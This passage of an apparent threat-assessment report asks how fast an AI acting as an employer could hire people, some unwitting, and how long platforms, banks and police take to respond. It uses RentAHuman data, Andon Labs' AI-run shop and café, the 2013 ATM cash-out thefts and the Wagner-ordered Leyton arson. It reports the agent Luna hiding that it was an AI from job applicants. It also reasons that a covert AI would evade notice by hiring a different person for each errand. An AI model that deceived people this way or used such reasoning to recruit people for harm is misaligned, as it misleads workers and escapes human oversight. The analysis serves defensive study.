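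RentAHuman's home page invites employers to check a worker's verification and review the proof before paying, but it does not describe how the platform checks the tasks themselves. An administrator reviews disputes, but a dispute starts after someone has accepted a job, and by then an unwitting worker may already have done the harm. The team has three people, so it would probably need software to screen a much larger number of posts. In March the founders were still sorting out payment errors by hand.

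The only later measurement suggests that hiring had not become much more dependable. In the May 31 snapshot, YeckehZaare found that 531 of 981 posts (54%) had been cancelled, compared with 16.5% in February. Some of that increase may reflect the site's age, since cancelled posts accumulate, and a post may be cancelled even if someone wanted the job. Applicants may also have become scarcer, as only 404 of the 779 posts that offered actual tasks showed any applications. The snapshot was incomplete because every search of the "recruiting" task category failed.

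By then, nearly half of the 779 tasks (378) required some physical action, whereas in February 91.7% of tasks had allowed remote work. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a task can be both physical and remote, such as photographing one's own kitchen for an employer abroad. Among tasks that the platform labeled as coming from an agent or bot, 75% involved physical action, compared with 45% of those labeled "human". YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis for a future study, because the agent tasks came from few employer names and many of them were for research fieldwork.

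Employers often wanted to know more about workers than workers could learn about them. They asked for proof of the worker's identity in about 31% of the tasks and for a photograph in 37%. An agent, by contrast, can open an account with a name and an email address. The platform had begun to label some employers as agents or bots, which it had not done in February, but workers still cannot rely on these labels.

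YeckehZaare also checked which posts were still public after ten days. Posts that required a lot of intrusive proof from workers had not clearly disappeared more often than the rest. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring removals on the site, but it is a weak measure, because a task can require an identity card for good reasons and a harmful task may require no proof. The rival sites offer no better evidence, since Human Pages had no open tasks and GoHireHumans had four when YeckehZaare looked again in August.

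## Andon Market, a shop whose staff were hired by an AI

Staffing a shop is harder than ordering a single errand on RentAHuman, because a shop needs people who come back every day. In 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that studies how AI agents behave when they run real businesses, gave Luna, the agent that later dismissed an employee for lateness, the job of staffing one. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. According to dev.ua's *AI opened a store for $100,000, then panicked*, they gave Luna internet access, a company payment card and a $100,000 spending limit, but no instructions on how to design the shop. Luna chose to sell books, candles, games, art prints and branded goods.

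### Minutes of work and days of waiting

The founders described the order of events in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026). Luna began with the brand and the stock. Once the goods had arrived, it decided that the shop needed someone to open it every day. Andon Labs' staff did this at first. Luna then advertised on Indeed and other job sites, invited 20 applicants to phone interviews and offered jobs to a handful of them.

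Claw Times, a news site that draws on Andon Labs' launch post, reports that within five minutes of being switched on, Luna had created profiles on three sites, written a job description, uploaded the company's articles of incorporation and published the advertisements. More than 100 people applied. This timing is hard to reconcile with the founders' account that hiring came after the stock. Luna may have advertised at once and hired later, or the five minutes may cover only the work on the advertisements.

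Luna also decided quickly. Petersson recalled that it sometimes offered a job about three minutes into the call, while the launch post gives 5 to 15 minutes. Even at 15 minutes each, the 20 interviews would have taken only five hours in total. Luna still turned down people with computer science backgrounds because they had never worked in a shop.

| Step | Time taken or date | Who set the pace |
|---|---|---|
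| Writing and publishing the advertisements | 5 minutes | Luna |
| Receiving more than 100 applications | not public | applicants |
| Deciding on an offer | 3 to 15 minutes into a call | Luna |
| Accepting the job and starting work | not public | new employees |
| Painting and furniture | not public | contractors |
| Opening the shop | April 1 or April 10, 2026 | everyone above |

Without dates for the advertisement and the first day at work, nobody outside the company can calculate the full hiring time. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that Luna wrote the staff handbook six days before hiring the worker it later dismissed. If the advertisements went up five minutes after Luna started, they preceded the handbook, so at least six days passed between the first advertisement and that hire. But that worker may have joined after the shop opened, in which case this minimum wouldn't apply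 to the first two employees.

Even the opening date is uncertain. Pirate Wires, an online magazine whose reporters visited the shop, gives April 1, and Claw Times gives April 10. The later date fits better with the launch post, which PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* dates to April 9. Perhaps the shop opened quietly on April 1 and held its grand opening on April 10.

Luna also needed people for one-off jobs. It commissioned a muralist to paint the shop's logo. According to AI Directory, a listing site for AI products, Luna found painting and furniture contractors through Yelp, a review site for local businesses. An agent can search Yelp in seconds, but then has to wait until a painter has a free day.

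The restaurant chain Chipotle offers a comparison with ordinary hiring. In June 2026, *Fortune*, the magazine that published Lichtenberg (2026), reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that an AI recruiting assistant had cut Chipotle's hiring time from 12 days to 4. This figure comes from one company, for jobs much like those in a shop, and jobs that require several rounds of interviews usually take longer to fill. The assistant probably saved the days that applications had spent waiting for a busy manager. Much of the remaining time is presumably what applicants need to reply, think it over or give notice elsewhere, which Luna could not shorten either.

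### What Andon Labs supplied

According to SFist (2026), Petersson told Business Insider that people helped with the initial setup, such as signing the lease, and that Luna sometimes struggled with legal matters such as permits. Luna also could not have paid for the full three-year lease, which at about $7,500 a month comes to $270,000, nearly three times its spending limit.

The shop's workers have contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. This protected them from Luna's mistakes. Having a company behind it also spared Luna several steps that an AI acting alone would have to complete. Job sites received a real company's papers, and the payment card belonged to an existing bank customer. Andon Labs had done this groundwork before Luna began, so the five minutes for advertising don't include the time needed to set up a company and open an account.

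Human help continued after the opening. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days into the project, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. It took broken tools, missing abilities and doubts about strategy to a human "Board". Luna was replying to skeptics who had asked for logs separating its decisions from those of humans, and its post is weaker evidence than those logs would be. The founders, however, said that while Luna was hiring, they only watched.

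### What the mistakes cost

Luna forgot to schedule anyone for one day of the opening weekend, which was the Saturday after the grand opening according to Metodo Viral, a marketing site. Luna emailed its employees and found someone for the afternoon shift, so the shop lost about half a day. A shop can make up for a lost morning, but an employer who needed a worker at a door at a fixed time would have failed.

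Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the attempt to system errors. No public account gives the time lost. It would depend on how soon Luna noticed the mistake, because a new search takes little time but waiting for a painter who never arrives could take a whole day.

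Supervising the staff went worse than recruiting them. The handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if the lateness continued. The employee Luna dismissed had once opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone. TechFeed reports that Luna recorded only six of the employee's 17 late arrivals. According to Stan, Luna had forgotten the policy, which it had written itself. Luna decided to dismiss the employee in August, only after people at Andon Labs had reminded it of the rules, and they carried out the dismissal.

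These failures are relevant to whether an AI could direct many workers at once. Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, took orders from about 25 *Fortune* journalists before a conference. Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made and then bought everything the night before. The goods arrived barely in time. Petersson explained that the agent does well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. An agent can send a hundred messages in seconds, but it also has to keep track of what each person has agreed to do. Newer models may be better at this, and an employer could give each worker a separate agent.

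### What applicants knew about their boss

Andon Labs writes on its website that Luna disclosed that it was an AI "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it." SFist reports that Luna began its interviews with the two people it hired without telling them that an AI would be their only boss. According to Claw Times, when Andon Labs questioned the omission, Luna answered that mentioning the AI in the advertisement would confuse candidates and put good ones off.

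Luna therefore withheld the fact that it was an AI to make recruiting easier, although nobody had told it to hide anything. The applicants knew what the work was and which company would pay them, but some may not have known who was choosing them. The interviews took place by voice, so a phone call does not reliably reveal that the employer is a machine. The secret would have been hard to keep for long because the press covered the shop from its first week.

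### The Stockholm café and the labor inspection

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month and put an AI agent called Mona in charge. The company again provided the lease and the starting money. According to Andon Labs' account in Euronews (2026), the AI also handled the permits this time, and it found suppliers, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff.

The café's dates are clearer than the shop's. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* reports that the barista Kajetan Grzelczak thought the April 1 job posting was a joke, then had a 30-minute interview with the AI and accepted. Mona went live on April 18, according to Business Today (2026). If Grzelczak was working that day, no more than 17 days passed between the posting and his first shift. That is longer than Chipotle's 12 days, but the café may not have been ready for him sooner.

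Grzelczak and his colleagues soon had to correct their manager, Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

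Petersson told *Fortune* at a conference on June 1 that the café had also passed an inspection by Sweden's labor protection authorities. His is the only account of the inspection, and it includes neither the date nor what the inspectors checked. Still, it gives a rough limit of two months from the job posting for the authorities to notice the café, inspect it and reach a decision. An employer in hiding would have been harder to find than this café, which had a street address, a named owner and plenty of publicity.

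Neither business has done well. By late April Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth of goods. The café had made more than $5,700 in sales by early May, but less than $5,000 of its original budget was left, as Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports. In September Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a visitor's report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. It also says Andon Labs was opening up its platform, which could let other people start similar businesses. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported in November that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI model cost as much as the café earned, or more.

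The shop still had human employees when a radio producer visited for KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, which covers the aftermath of the August dismissal.

### A lasting job compared with an errand

Luna and Mona show that an AI can do the employer's share of recruitment in a few hours of work. The rest of the hiring time depended on applicants, contractors, deliveries and officials. For a long-term job, this wait is probably days or weeks, but someone hired for an errand can start at once, without a lease, permit or employment contract.

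The wait would also give defenders more to notice. If the café had been a cover for something harmful that could begin only on opening day, defenders would have had at least 17 days from the job posting to respond. During that time, a landlord, a permit office, an electricity company and several suppliers dealt with the business. Any of them could have raised an alarm, but the café would have looked to them like any other new café.

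Lasting employment also gives workers time to learn about their employer. The baristas saw Mona's strange orders week after week. Someone hired to carry a single parcel would see only an address and a payment. An AI that wanted unwitting workers would therefore do better to hire a different person for each task than to keep a permanent staff, as long as no task required experience or trust. It would also avoid a regular payroll, which neither the shop nor the café could have covered from its sales.

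Andon Labs ran both businesses openly, and nobody was trying to stop them. The job sites had no reason to remove the advertisements, and the bank had no reason to block the card, so the two cases don't show how long a platform or payment provider would take to recognize a harmful AI employer. They also make hiring look easier than it would be for an AI acting in secret, which would have to find its own company, bank account and a tenant for the lease, or persuade a person to lend it theirs.

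## The cash machine thefts of 2012 and 2013

Nobody was trying to stop Andon Labs, but banks, card companies and police all had good reason to stop the gang that stole about $45 million from cash machines in two thefts, in December 2012 and February 2013.

US prosecutors explained the method in a Department of Justice press release of May 9, 2013, *Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted*. Hackers broke into the computers of a card processor, a company that handles card payments for banks, and removed the withdrawal limits on a few prepaid debit cards. The organizers sent the card numbers to crews in many countries. The crews copied the numbers onto blank cards, waited for the organizers to send the PINs, and then began withdrawing cash. Criminals call this an "unlimited operation" and the people who withdraw the cash "cashers".

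The Christian Science Monitor's *How do you get $45 million from ATMs?* also gives the number of card accounts and how long the first theft lasted.

| | December 22, 2012 | February 19–20, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank that issued the cards | RAKBANK, United Arab Emirates | Bank Muscat, Oman |
| Card accounts | 5 | 12 |
| Countries | about 20 | 24 |
| Withdrawals | more than 4,500 | about 36,000 |
| Amount stolen | about $5 million | about $40 million |
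| Duration | under 3 hours | about 10 hours |

### One night in New York

The New York crew took part in both thefts. In December it collected nearly $400,000 from about 750 withdrawals in 2 hours and 25 minutes. In February its members were already standing at machines across Manhattan, waiting for word, according to the *New York Times* story *In Hours, Thieves Took $45 Million in A.T.M. Scheme* (2013). They had planned their routes, and a Secret Service agent quoted in FinTech Futures' *Global ATM Hacker Sentenced to 8 Years in Prison* said they knew Broadway had many machines close together.

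Cameras at the machines recorded one man's route. The podcaster Jack Rhysider reports his stop at 4:31 p.m., and The Verge's *Cyber caper* reports the two later ones.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:00 p.m. | The crew starts withdrawing money |
| 4:31 p.m. | The man makes five withdrawals at a bank on the Upper West Side, for $4,015 |
| 9:24 p.m. | He makes seven withdrawals in a deli at 59th Street and Third Avenue, for about $5,620 |
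| 9:55 p.m. | He makes four withdrawals at a bank ten blocks north, for $4,000 |
| 1:26 a.m. | The crew makes its last withdrawal |

By then the crew had made 2,904 withdrawals and collected $2.4 million, about $830 each time. Prosecutors first charged eight people, who would each have needed to make a withdrawal every 104 seconds. They later charged six more, and a crew of 14 would have needed only one withdrawal per person every three minutes. If crews elsewhere worked at the same speed, between 100 and 175 people could have carried out the whole theft.

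The organizers watched the withdrawals live on the processor's computers, so they knew how much each crew had taken and were hard to cheat. They paid nobody in advance because the cashers kept a share of the cash. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five New Arrests In $45 Million International Cyberheist Case* describes how one member packed about $800,000 into luggage on March 2, and others took it to Florida by bus for the crew's leader, Alberto Lajud-Peña.

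### Recruiting in advance

The New York crew's hiring time was probably a few minutes if measured from the start signal, but the organizers had decided to use people long before that.

Little is known about the recruitment. Rhysider reports that Lajud-Peña brought in friends from high school, one of whom drove a school bus and asked other drivers to join. Rhysider openly imagines many details of the story, so this account needs some caution. Prosecutors say the crew's part in the scheme began around October 2012. If recruitment began then and ended by the December theft, it took at most 12 weeks. For the February theft, the organizers could reuse the same crew and needed little or no new recruitment.

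The organizers' network may have been even older. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Mastermind of Global Cybercrime Campaigns Extradited to the United States* identifies the chief organizer as Ercan Findikoglu, a Turkish citizen, who later pleaded guilty. He worked through a small group of trusted people, who passed the card data to the crew leaders. He had organized a similar theft in February 2011, when crews in at least 18 countries took about $10 million, so some of the same people may have been available for the later thefts.

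When people are recruited in advance, the time spent hiring them is not counted in how long the operation takes, as with the on-call workers in *Crowds in Two Seconds*. The weeks of recruitment gave defenders no extra time, because a conversation between two bus drivers leaves no job post for a platform to review.

This approach is risky for the organizer because everyone recruited in advance has time to talk, and cashers who carry blank cards from machine to machine are unlikely to believe the work is honest. The organizer would need to trust them or withhold the plan until the last moment. No public account of the New York thefts mentions anyone warning the police.

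### A long window and a short one

The preparation took far longer than the thefts. In an interview included in Rhysider's podcast, Loretta Lynch, the chief federal prosecutor in Brooklyn, said that hackers need two to eighteen months to gain this much control over a processor. In principle, this gave defenders months to respond.

In practice, only the processors could have seen the intruders. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Plead Guilty* explains that the hackers also tampered with the safeguards that would have alerted their victims. Using prepaid cards also helped them avoid notice. Lynch pointed out that people would notice if the limit on their own debit card jumped to $40 million, as it did on the New York crew's account, but a prepaid card is not tied to anyone's bank account. The most obvious sign also came late, since hackers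 in such thefts usually remove the limits just before the withdrawals start, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a news site about computer crime.

Once the withdrawals began, the theft grew by about $4 million an hour, so blocking all 12 accounts after one hour would have saved roughly $36 million.

No public document records when anyone blocked the cards. However, Carrier Management (2013) reports that the whole New York crew used copies of a single card number. That number still worked at 1:26 a.m., so detection and response together took at least 10 hours and 26 minutes. They took longer if the crew stopped for a reason other than a blocked card, such as full backpacks.

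The time of day may have contributed to the delay. The theft began at 3 p.m. in New York, which was midnight in Oman, when most of Bank Muscat's staff were presumably asleep. The last New York withdrawal came at 10:26 on Wednesday morning in Oman. Perhaps employees arrived for work, saw the transactions and had the cards blocked, but the bank has not confirmed this. Bank Muscat (2013) told investors on February 25 that the 12 cards had been used for transactions worth 15 million rials, or about $39 million.

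A manager at the American Bankers Association told The Verge that the speed of the transactions "frustrated detection to some degree." But the withdrawals went on for ten hours, which is a long time for automated detection. In New York alone, the crew used the same card number to withdraw cash every 13 seconds, often at machines far apart. A limit of 20 withdrawals per card per day would have stopped the New York crew in under five minutes and kept the worldwide loss below $300,000. The hackers controlled the limits at the processor, so someone else, such as the card network, would have had to enforce this one.

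Police in Germany were much quicker. GMA Network's *Germany arrests two Dutch suspected of cyber crime bank heist* reports that, according to prosecutors, police caught two Dutch cashers on February 19 while they were withdrawing 170,000 euros in Düsseldorf. The theft began at 9 p.m. German time, so if the date is exact, police caught them within three hours. Yet the New York crew kept withdrawing money until after 7 a.m. German time. The arrests did not stop the other cashers because they had their own copies of the cards. To end the theft, someone had to recognize that the cards were part of a larger scheme and get the accounts blocked.

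### How long the arrests took

The other known arrests came weeks or months later.

| Date | Days after February 19, 2013 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 27, 2013 | 36 | Police arrest the first New York suspect as he tries to leave the country |
| April 3 | 43 | Police arrest a second in Yonkers, north of the city |
| April 15 | 55 | Three more surrender |
| May 8 | 78 | Police arrest another two |
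| May 9 | 79 | The court unseals the indictment |
| November | about 9 months | Police arrest five more New York suspects |
| December 18 | 302 | Police arrest Findikoglu in Frankfurt |
| February 4, 2014 | 350 | Police arrest three suspects in The Hague |

The last entry comes from the Washington Examiner's *Germany* (2014). Lajud-Peña is not in the table because he fled to the Dominican Republic, where gunmen killed him on April 27.

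Even the fastest of these arrests came after the money had been stolen. The arrests may have prevented further thefts, especially Findikoglu's arrest, since the Secret Service linked him to worldwide cash machine thefts from 2010 until his capture. But the early arrests also warned the organizers. When Findikoglu learned that police had arrested a member of a New York crew, he told an accomplice to destroy evidence.

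### Warnings between the two thefts

The second theft came 59 days after the first. By then, the card industry had received several warnings. MasterCard had told the Secret Service about the December theft soon after the withdrawals ended, according to the *New York Times* story. Visa warned banks and processors in a confidential alert, *ATM Cash-Out Fraud Cases* (2013), that further attempts "may be imminent". ASIS International's *Hackers find a new way to make maximum cash withdrawals* (2013) dates the alert to around January 10, about 40 days before the second theft. KrebsOnSecurity (2013) made the danger public on February 6, 13 days before the theft.

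KrebsOnSecurity described two thefts in late December whose dates and amounts differ from those in the indictment, so Visa may also have been reacting to other cases, which would only have made its warning stronger. There were also older examples, including one in 2008 when thieves took $9 million from more than 2,100 machines in at least 280 cities, in what Scientific American's *Hackers indicted for 12-hour ATM attack that netted $9 million* calls a 12-hour spree.

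The January alert probably came too late to keep the hackers out. Even if they needed only two months, the shortest time in Lynch's estimate, they would have started on the second processor around December 19, before the first theft. But Visa gave other advice that could have worked with the hackers already inside. It told card issuers to watch how quickly withdrawals followed one another on each card and restrict excessive amounts. It asked the companies that process cash machine transactions to contact the issuer immediately if they saw something suspicious.

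The first theft should have warned the industry, and to some extent it did. This alert went to Visa's clients and both thefts used MasterCard cards, but the second processor handled both brands and had presumably received the alert. Someone either did not follow its advice or relied on checks that the hackers had disabled.

The police could also have used those 59 days to look for the New York crew, whom the cameras had probably photographed in December. Arresting its members before February would have been worthwhile, but New York accounted for only 6% of the $40 million, and the organizers might have found replacements.

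### Later thefts

Thieves continued to use the same method after Findikoglu's arrest. KrebsOnSecurity reports that they stole almost $570,000 from the National Bank of Blacksburg, a small bank in Virginia, over a holiday weekend in May 2016, making withdrawals from Saturday until Monday. The bank had more than seven months to prepare for another attack, but in January 2017 thieves took almost $2 million, again between a Saturday and a Monday. Neither theft is evidence that monitoring had become faster, at least at small banks.

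The next warning came before the theft, on Friday, August 10, 2018, when the FBI privately alerted banks that criminals were planning a worldwide cash machine theft in the coming days. The FBI did not know which company the hackers had broken into. The next day, crews in 28 countries used copied cards to withdraw about $11.5 million from Cosmos Bank in India, as KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reports. The FBI had sent its alert to US banks, according to The Register's *India's Cosmos bank raided for $13m by hackers* (2018), so Cosmos may never have seen it.

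Sources disagree about how long the Cosmos withdrawals lasted. In Computing's *ATM hackers steal $13.5m in 28 countries from India's Cosmos Bank*, the bank's chairman gives 2 hours and 13 minutes, whereas The Register gives seven hours. Both are shorter than the February 2013 withdrawals, which took ten hours. If the chairman is right, the Cosmos thieves also stole money faster than the 2013 thieves, at more than $5 million an hour.

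It is also unclear who noticed first. The chairman said the bank had shut down its servers after seeing abnormal transactions, but Computing reports that India's central bank alerted the bank. Visa said its own systems had identified the problem quickly. Market Realist, retelling a BBC investigation, reports that the bank's staff knew about the suspicious activity but took some time to ask Visa to block the transactions. If so, much of the delay was response lag, which better detection alone would not have removed.

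Visa's statement suggests one improvement since 2013. A card network that watches transactions itself can notice a theft even when hackers have disabled the bank's checks. But Visa did not say how many minutes detection took, and one faster case does not show that the whole industry has improved. In its 2018 alert, the FBI still urged banks to require a second person's approval for large increases in balances or withdrawal limits. Criminals could also still copy card data onto magnetic stripes, as the New York crew had done.

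The hackers still had access to Cosmos Bank's systems after the cards were blocked. Two days after the withdrawals, they sent nearly $2 million to an account in Hong Kong by bank transfer.

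## The Leyton warehouse arson and other hired attacks in Europe

The New York cash machine crew included old school friends and had weeks to prepare, but a group in London seems to have needed less than a day. On the night of March 20, 2024, they set fire to a warehouse on an industrial estate in Leyton, east London, where two companies handled goods bound for Ukraine, including humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite internet equipment. Sixty firefighters fought the blaze, which caused about £1.3 million in damage. Nobody was hurt, although there were flats a few meters away.

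The order came from the Wagner Group, a mercenary organization that the Russian leadership had brought under its direct control in 2023. Wagner recruited Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicestershire, over the messaging app Telegram, and Earl found the others. Police later extracted more than 5,700 instant messages from Earl's phone, so the case is unusually well documented.

### How long the hiring took

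Most dates in the timeline come from the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks*, which Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb delivered in October 2025. The March 16 order comes from messages quoted in the BBC's *Why small-time criminals burned a London warehouse for Russia's mercenary group Wagner*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 23, 2023 | Earl joins a Wagner chat on Telegram with 47 other members |
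| By March 16, 2024 | A Telegram account called Privet Bot gives Earl his first task and points out the warehouse |
| March 17 | Ashton Evans, who buys drugs from Earl, receives part of the estate's postcode |
| March 20 | Earl offers the job to Jake Reeves, who recruits his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah brings in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena finds a driver |
| March 20, after 11:30 p.m. | Rose starts the fire while Mensah films it for Earl |
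| 20 minutes later | Mensah tells Earl that both units are burning |

The hiring time depends on whose decision it is measured from. Earl first made contact 271 days before the fire, but he seems to have had no orders for most of that time. Earlier in March he was still asking another account whether he should go and fight in Ukraine. Privet Bot then recruited him. The Week's *How did the Wagner Group recruit young British men for arson attack?* cites a *New York Times* report that the first order came within 24 hours, presumably counted from Earl's first exchange with the Privet Bot account. The fire came about four days after the order, and apparently less than one day after Earl's offer to Reeves.

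That last figure depends on a single sentence, in which the judge returns to March 20 and then describes the offer to Reeves. She may have meant only to return to the subject of the attack, not to date the offer. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London* and *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed* both give the order in which the men joined and report that three of them met on the evening of March 20, but neither dates the offer. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation* gives only the month in which Earl commissioned the attack.

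A same-day offer still fits the rest of the evidence. When she sentenced Earl, the judge said he knew from Leyton that such plans "could come together at very short notice". Even if Reeves heard about the job earlier, he can't have heard much before March 16, when Earl apparently received it himself. Hiring the crew therefore took at most about four days.

Four steps of recruitment led from Earl to the driver. Earl contacted Reeves through a Telegram group that connected criminals. After that, people mostly recruited acquaintances. Reeves knew Mensah from college, and Asmena knew the driver through his mother. In MIT's balloon network, people signed up on average a little over nine hours after the person who invited them. At that pace, four steps would have taken a day and a half. The Leyton chain was probably faster because each person needed only one or two others, lived in the same part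 of London as them, and could call them directly.

DARPA had hoped that people would resist a chain of recruitment if its purpose was bad. In Leyton, several people drew friends or acquaintances into a serious crime, and Mensah agreed to do it for a man he had never met. This is one short chain, and anyone who turned the job down would not appear in the case. But an employer who needs four people can put up with many refusals.

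### Paid late or not at all

The attackers set the fire without waiting to be paid. Mensah followed the first news reports online and soon began pressing Earl for payment. He and Reeves were still pressing weeks later.

Earl was supposed to receive £9,000, according to the BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London*. Reeves told a probation officer that he expected £8,000, and Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000. If both were telling the truth, the two men had been promised a total of about three times Earl's fee. Earl told a psychiatrist that he received 5,000 euros in cryptocurrency. Reeves said Earl told him he would get nothing, and the judge found no evidence that Mensah received his £20,000.

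The Leyton crew set the fire without an escrow to guarantee their payment. A bank looking for a suspicious payment to the crew before the fire would probably have found none.

AP's *Intelligence officials worry a sabotage campaign blamed on Russia is growing* reports that about 30 minutes after the fire started, Earl received a one-word message in Russian from his recruiter, Privet Bot: "Excellent". Privet Bot later justified withholding money by complaining that Earl had rushed into the job without approval and that a coordinated attack would have done more damage. The complaint may have been an excuse not to pay. If it was sincere, Earl was responsible for the speed, and a more obedient organizer would have taken longer.

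Only Earl knew at the time that the job was for Wagner, so everyone below him was an unwitting worker, but Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena knew they were taking part in a crime. According to the BBC's *Men 'livestreamed' Russia-linked arson plot, court hears*, the prosecutor accepted that the men who went to Leyton may have wanted only money. The jury acquitted the driver, who denied knowing what was going to happen.

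The judge ruled that an offense can have a terrorist connection even if the offender is unaware of it, though she gave the connection less weight for those who had not known. Mensah, Rose and Asmena received between seven and nine years in custody for the arson. Such sentences may deter people who suspect that a foreign state is behind a job, but the crew did not suspect this. Reeves did learn who was paying, but he boasted about it to a friend and asked Mensah to help with the next job.

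### Three weeks to the first arrest

| Date in 2024 | Days after the fire | Whom the police arrested |
|---|---|---|
| April 10 | 21 | Earl, the organizer |
| April 18 | 29 | Reeves, who recruited Mensah |
| April 19 | 30 | Mensah, who filmed the fire |
| May 22 | 63 | Evans, who knew about Earl's later plans |
| August 1 | 134 | Rose, who lit the fire, and Asmena |

Local officers investigated first. On March 30, another warehouse belonging to one of the two companies burned in Spain. When the London police learned of that fire, their Counter Terrorism Command took over the case. It arrested Earl 11 days after the Spanish fire. The London fire was obvious on the first night, but police took at least ten days to connect it with a wider campaign. They might have taken longer if the second fire had hit a different company.

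Security and traffic cameras had recorded the men and their car, and Rose had dropped a knife at the scene with his DNA on it, but he was among the last the police arrested. This was the right order for preventing further attacks, because Rose had done a job that someone else brought to him, while Earl was already looking for people to carry out the next attack.

The margin for the fire was −21 days, whichever event counts as the first signal. If it was the message that gave Evans part of the postcode, the response window was three days, while detection and response together took 24. If it was the fire itself, the window was zero, and detection and response took 21 days. After the message, a call from Evans to the police could have saved the warehouse. (The judge concluded that he knew about the attack in advance, although the jury had cleared him of failing to report it.) If there was no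 signal before the fire, no outsider could have helped.

### The attacks that did not happen

When police arrested Earl, he was planning attacks on a wine shop and a restaurant in Mayfair, central London, both with flats above them. The two businesses belonged to Evgeny Chichvarkin, an exiled Russian businessman who opposes the war in Ukraine. Earl had discussed using fire and explosives, as well as kidnapping Chichvarkin and sending him back to Russia.

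The BBC reports that Privet Bot had this job ready within two days of the Leyton fire. *The Telegraph*, as retold by The Week, says the request came before the fire. By the BBC's account, Earl had about 19 days to organize the attacks before his arrest. In that time he got someone to film the two buildings but had no crew ready.

One reason was the recruiter's caution. After Leyton, Privet Bot insisted on approving the next fire and knowing the time and place in advance. On April 9, the day before his arrest, Earl asked for "faster work with contracts", and the recruiter told him to be patient. Wagner's attempt to control the job more closely gave the police more time.

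Finding people for the more dangerous job was also harder. On March 30 Evans agreed to arrange it for £25,000, but he wanted to avoid hurting anyone and asked whether it had to be an explosion. He later told police he had only been pretending to cooperate so that Earl would refund him for bad drugs. Reeves also claimed to have been pretending, and the judge accepted that he may have hoped to get the money he was owed for Leyton. Both men had reason to play down their roles, but if either was telling the truth, Earl had less help than he thought. An employer on RentAHuman is in a similar position when many people apply but nobody completes the work.

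The judge considered the plans for the Mayfair attacks "moderately close to completion" and thought the attacks very likely if police had not arrested Earl. Counter Terrorism Policing found evidence of the plans only after his arrest. Because arresting an organizer for one crime also interrupts his others, the police had stopped the attacks before they knew about them.

Closing Earl's Telegram account would probably have achieved less than arresting him did. He also used iMessage, Snapchat, Signal and FaceTime, so he could have stayed in touch with most of his contacts. After his arrest, Reeves remained free for another eight days and Mensah for nine, but they did not attack Mayfair without him. According to The Week, Earl was the only one of the convicted men who had been in contact with Wagner.

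### Advertisements that stayed up

The most public evidence of the recruiting appeared months before the fire. In 2023 and 2024, Grey Zone, a Telegram channel that served as a mouthpiece for Wagner and had more than 500,000 subscribers, carried at least eight advertisements inviting people in Europe to act against Ukraine's supporters and to message Privet Bot.

At least one of these advertisements appeared before the end of 2023, so the recruiting was publicly visible at least 80 days before the fire. The police could not have learned from the advertisements to guard a warehouse in Leyton, but Telegram could have removed them and closed the account without knowing any target. Earl would then have needed another way to get his orders.

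Privet Bot was still recruiting on July 10, 2024, 112 days after the Leyton fire and 91 days after police arrested Earl, whose phone contained his messages with the account. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, went undercover to find out how the recruiting worked. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) reproduces a conversation from that day, in which the recruiter asks for a filmed practice exercise and promises cryptocurrency after a completed mission.

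Any action Telegram took against recruiting channels in those months did not stop this recruiter. Perhaps nobody asked the company to close the account, or investigators preferred to watch who wrote to it. Encryption is a less likely explanation for the delay, because half a million subscribers could read the advertisements, while Telegram's "secret chats" hide messages from everyone except the two people writing.

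### Other attacks linked to Russia

AP has documented more than 70 incidents in Europe linked to Russia since February 2022. KCSI, an intelligence studies center at King's College London, finds that arson has become the preferred method and that most targets have close links to Ukraine's war effort. The Leyton attack fits both patterns, though its crew was unusually young.

*Russia's low-level agents*, a Leiden University study, covers 145 people who carried out such work in Europe between 2022 and 2025. Most were men in their mid-thirties, and a disproportionate share came from Ukrainian, Russian, Moldovan and Bulgarian populations. Earl and the men he recruited, apart from the driver, were between 19 and 22 and lived in England. The networks in the study were hierarchical and kept their members apart from one another, as in Leyton, where only Earl dealt with Wagner.

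The study also finds that Russia reused its agents quite often. As with the New York crew, this shortens the hiring time for the second job. But the dataset may exaggerate how common reuse is, because someone who takes five jobs has five chances of getting caught, while someone who does one and goes home may never appear in any dataset.

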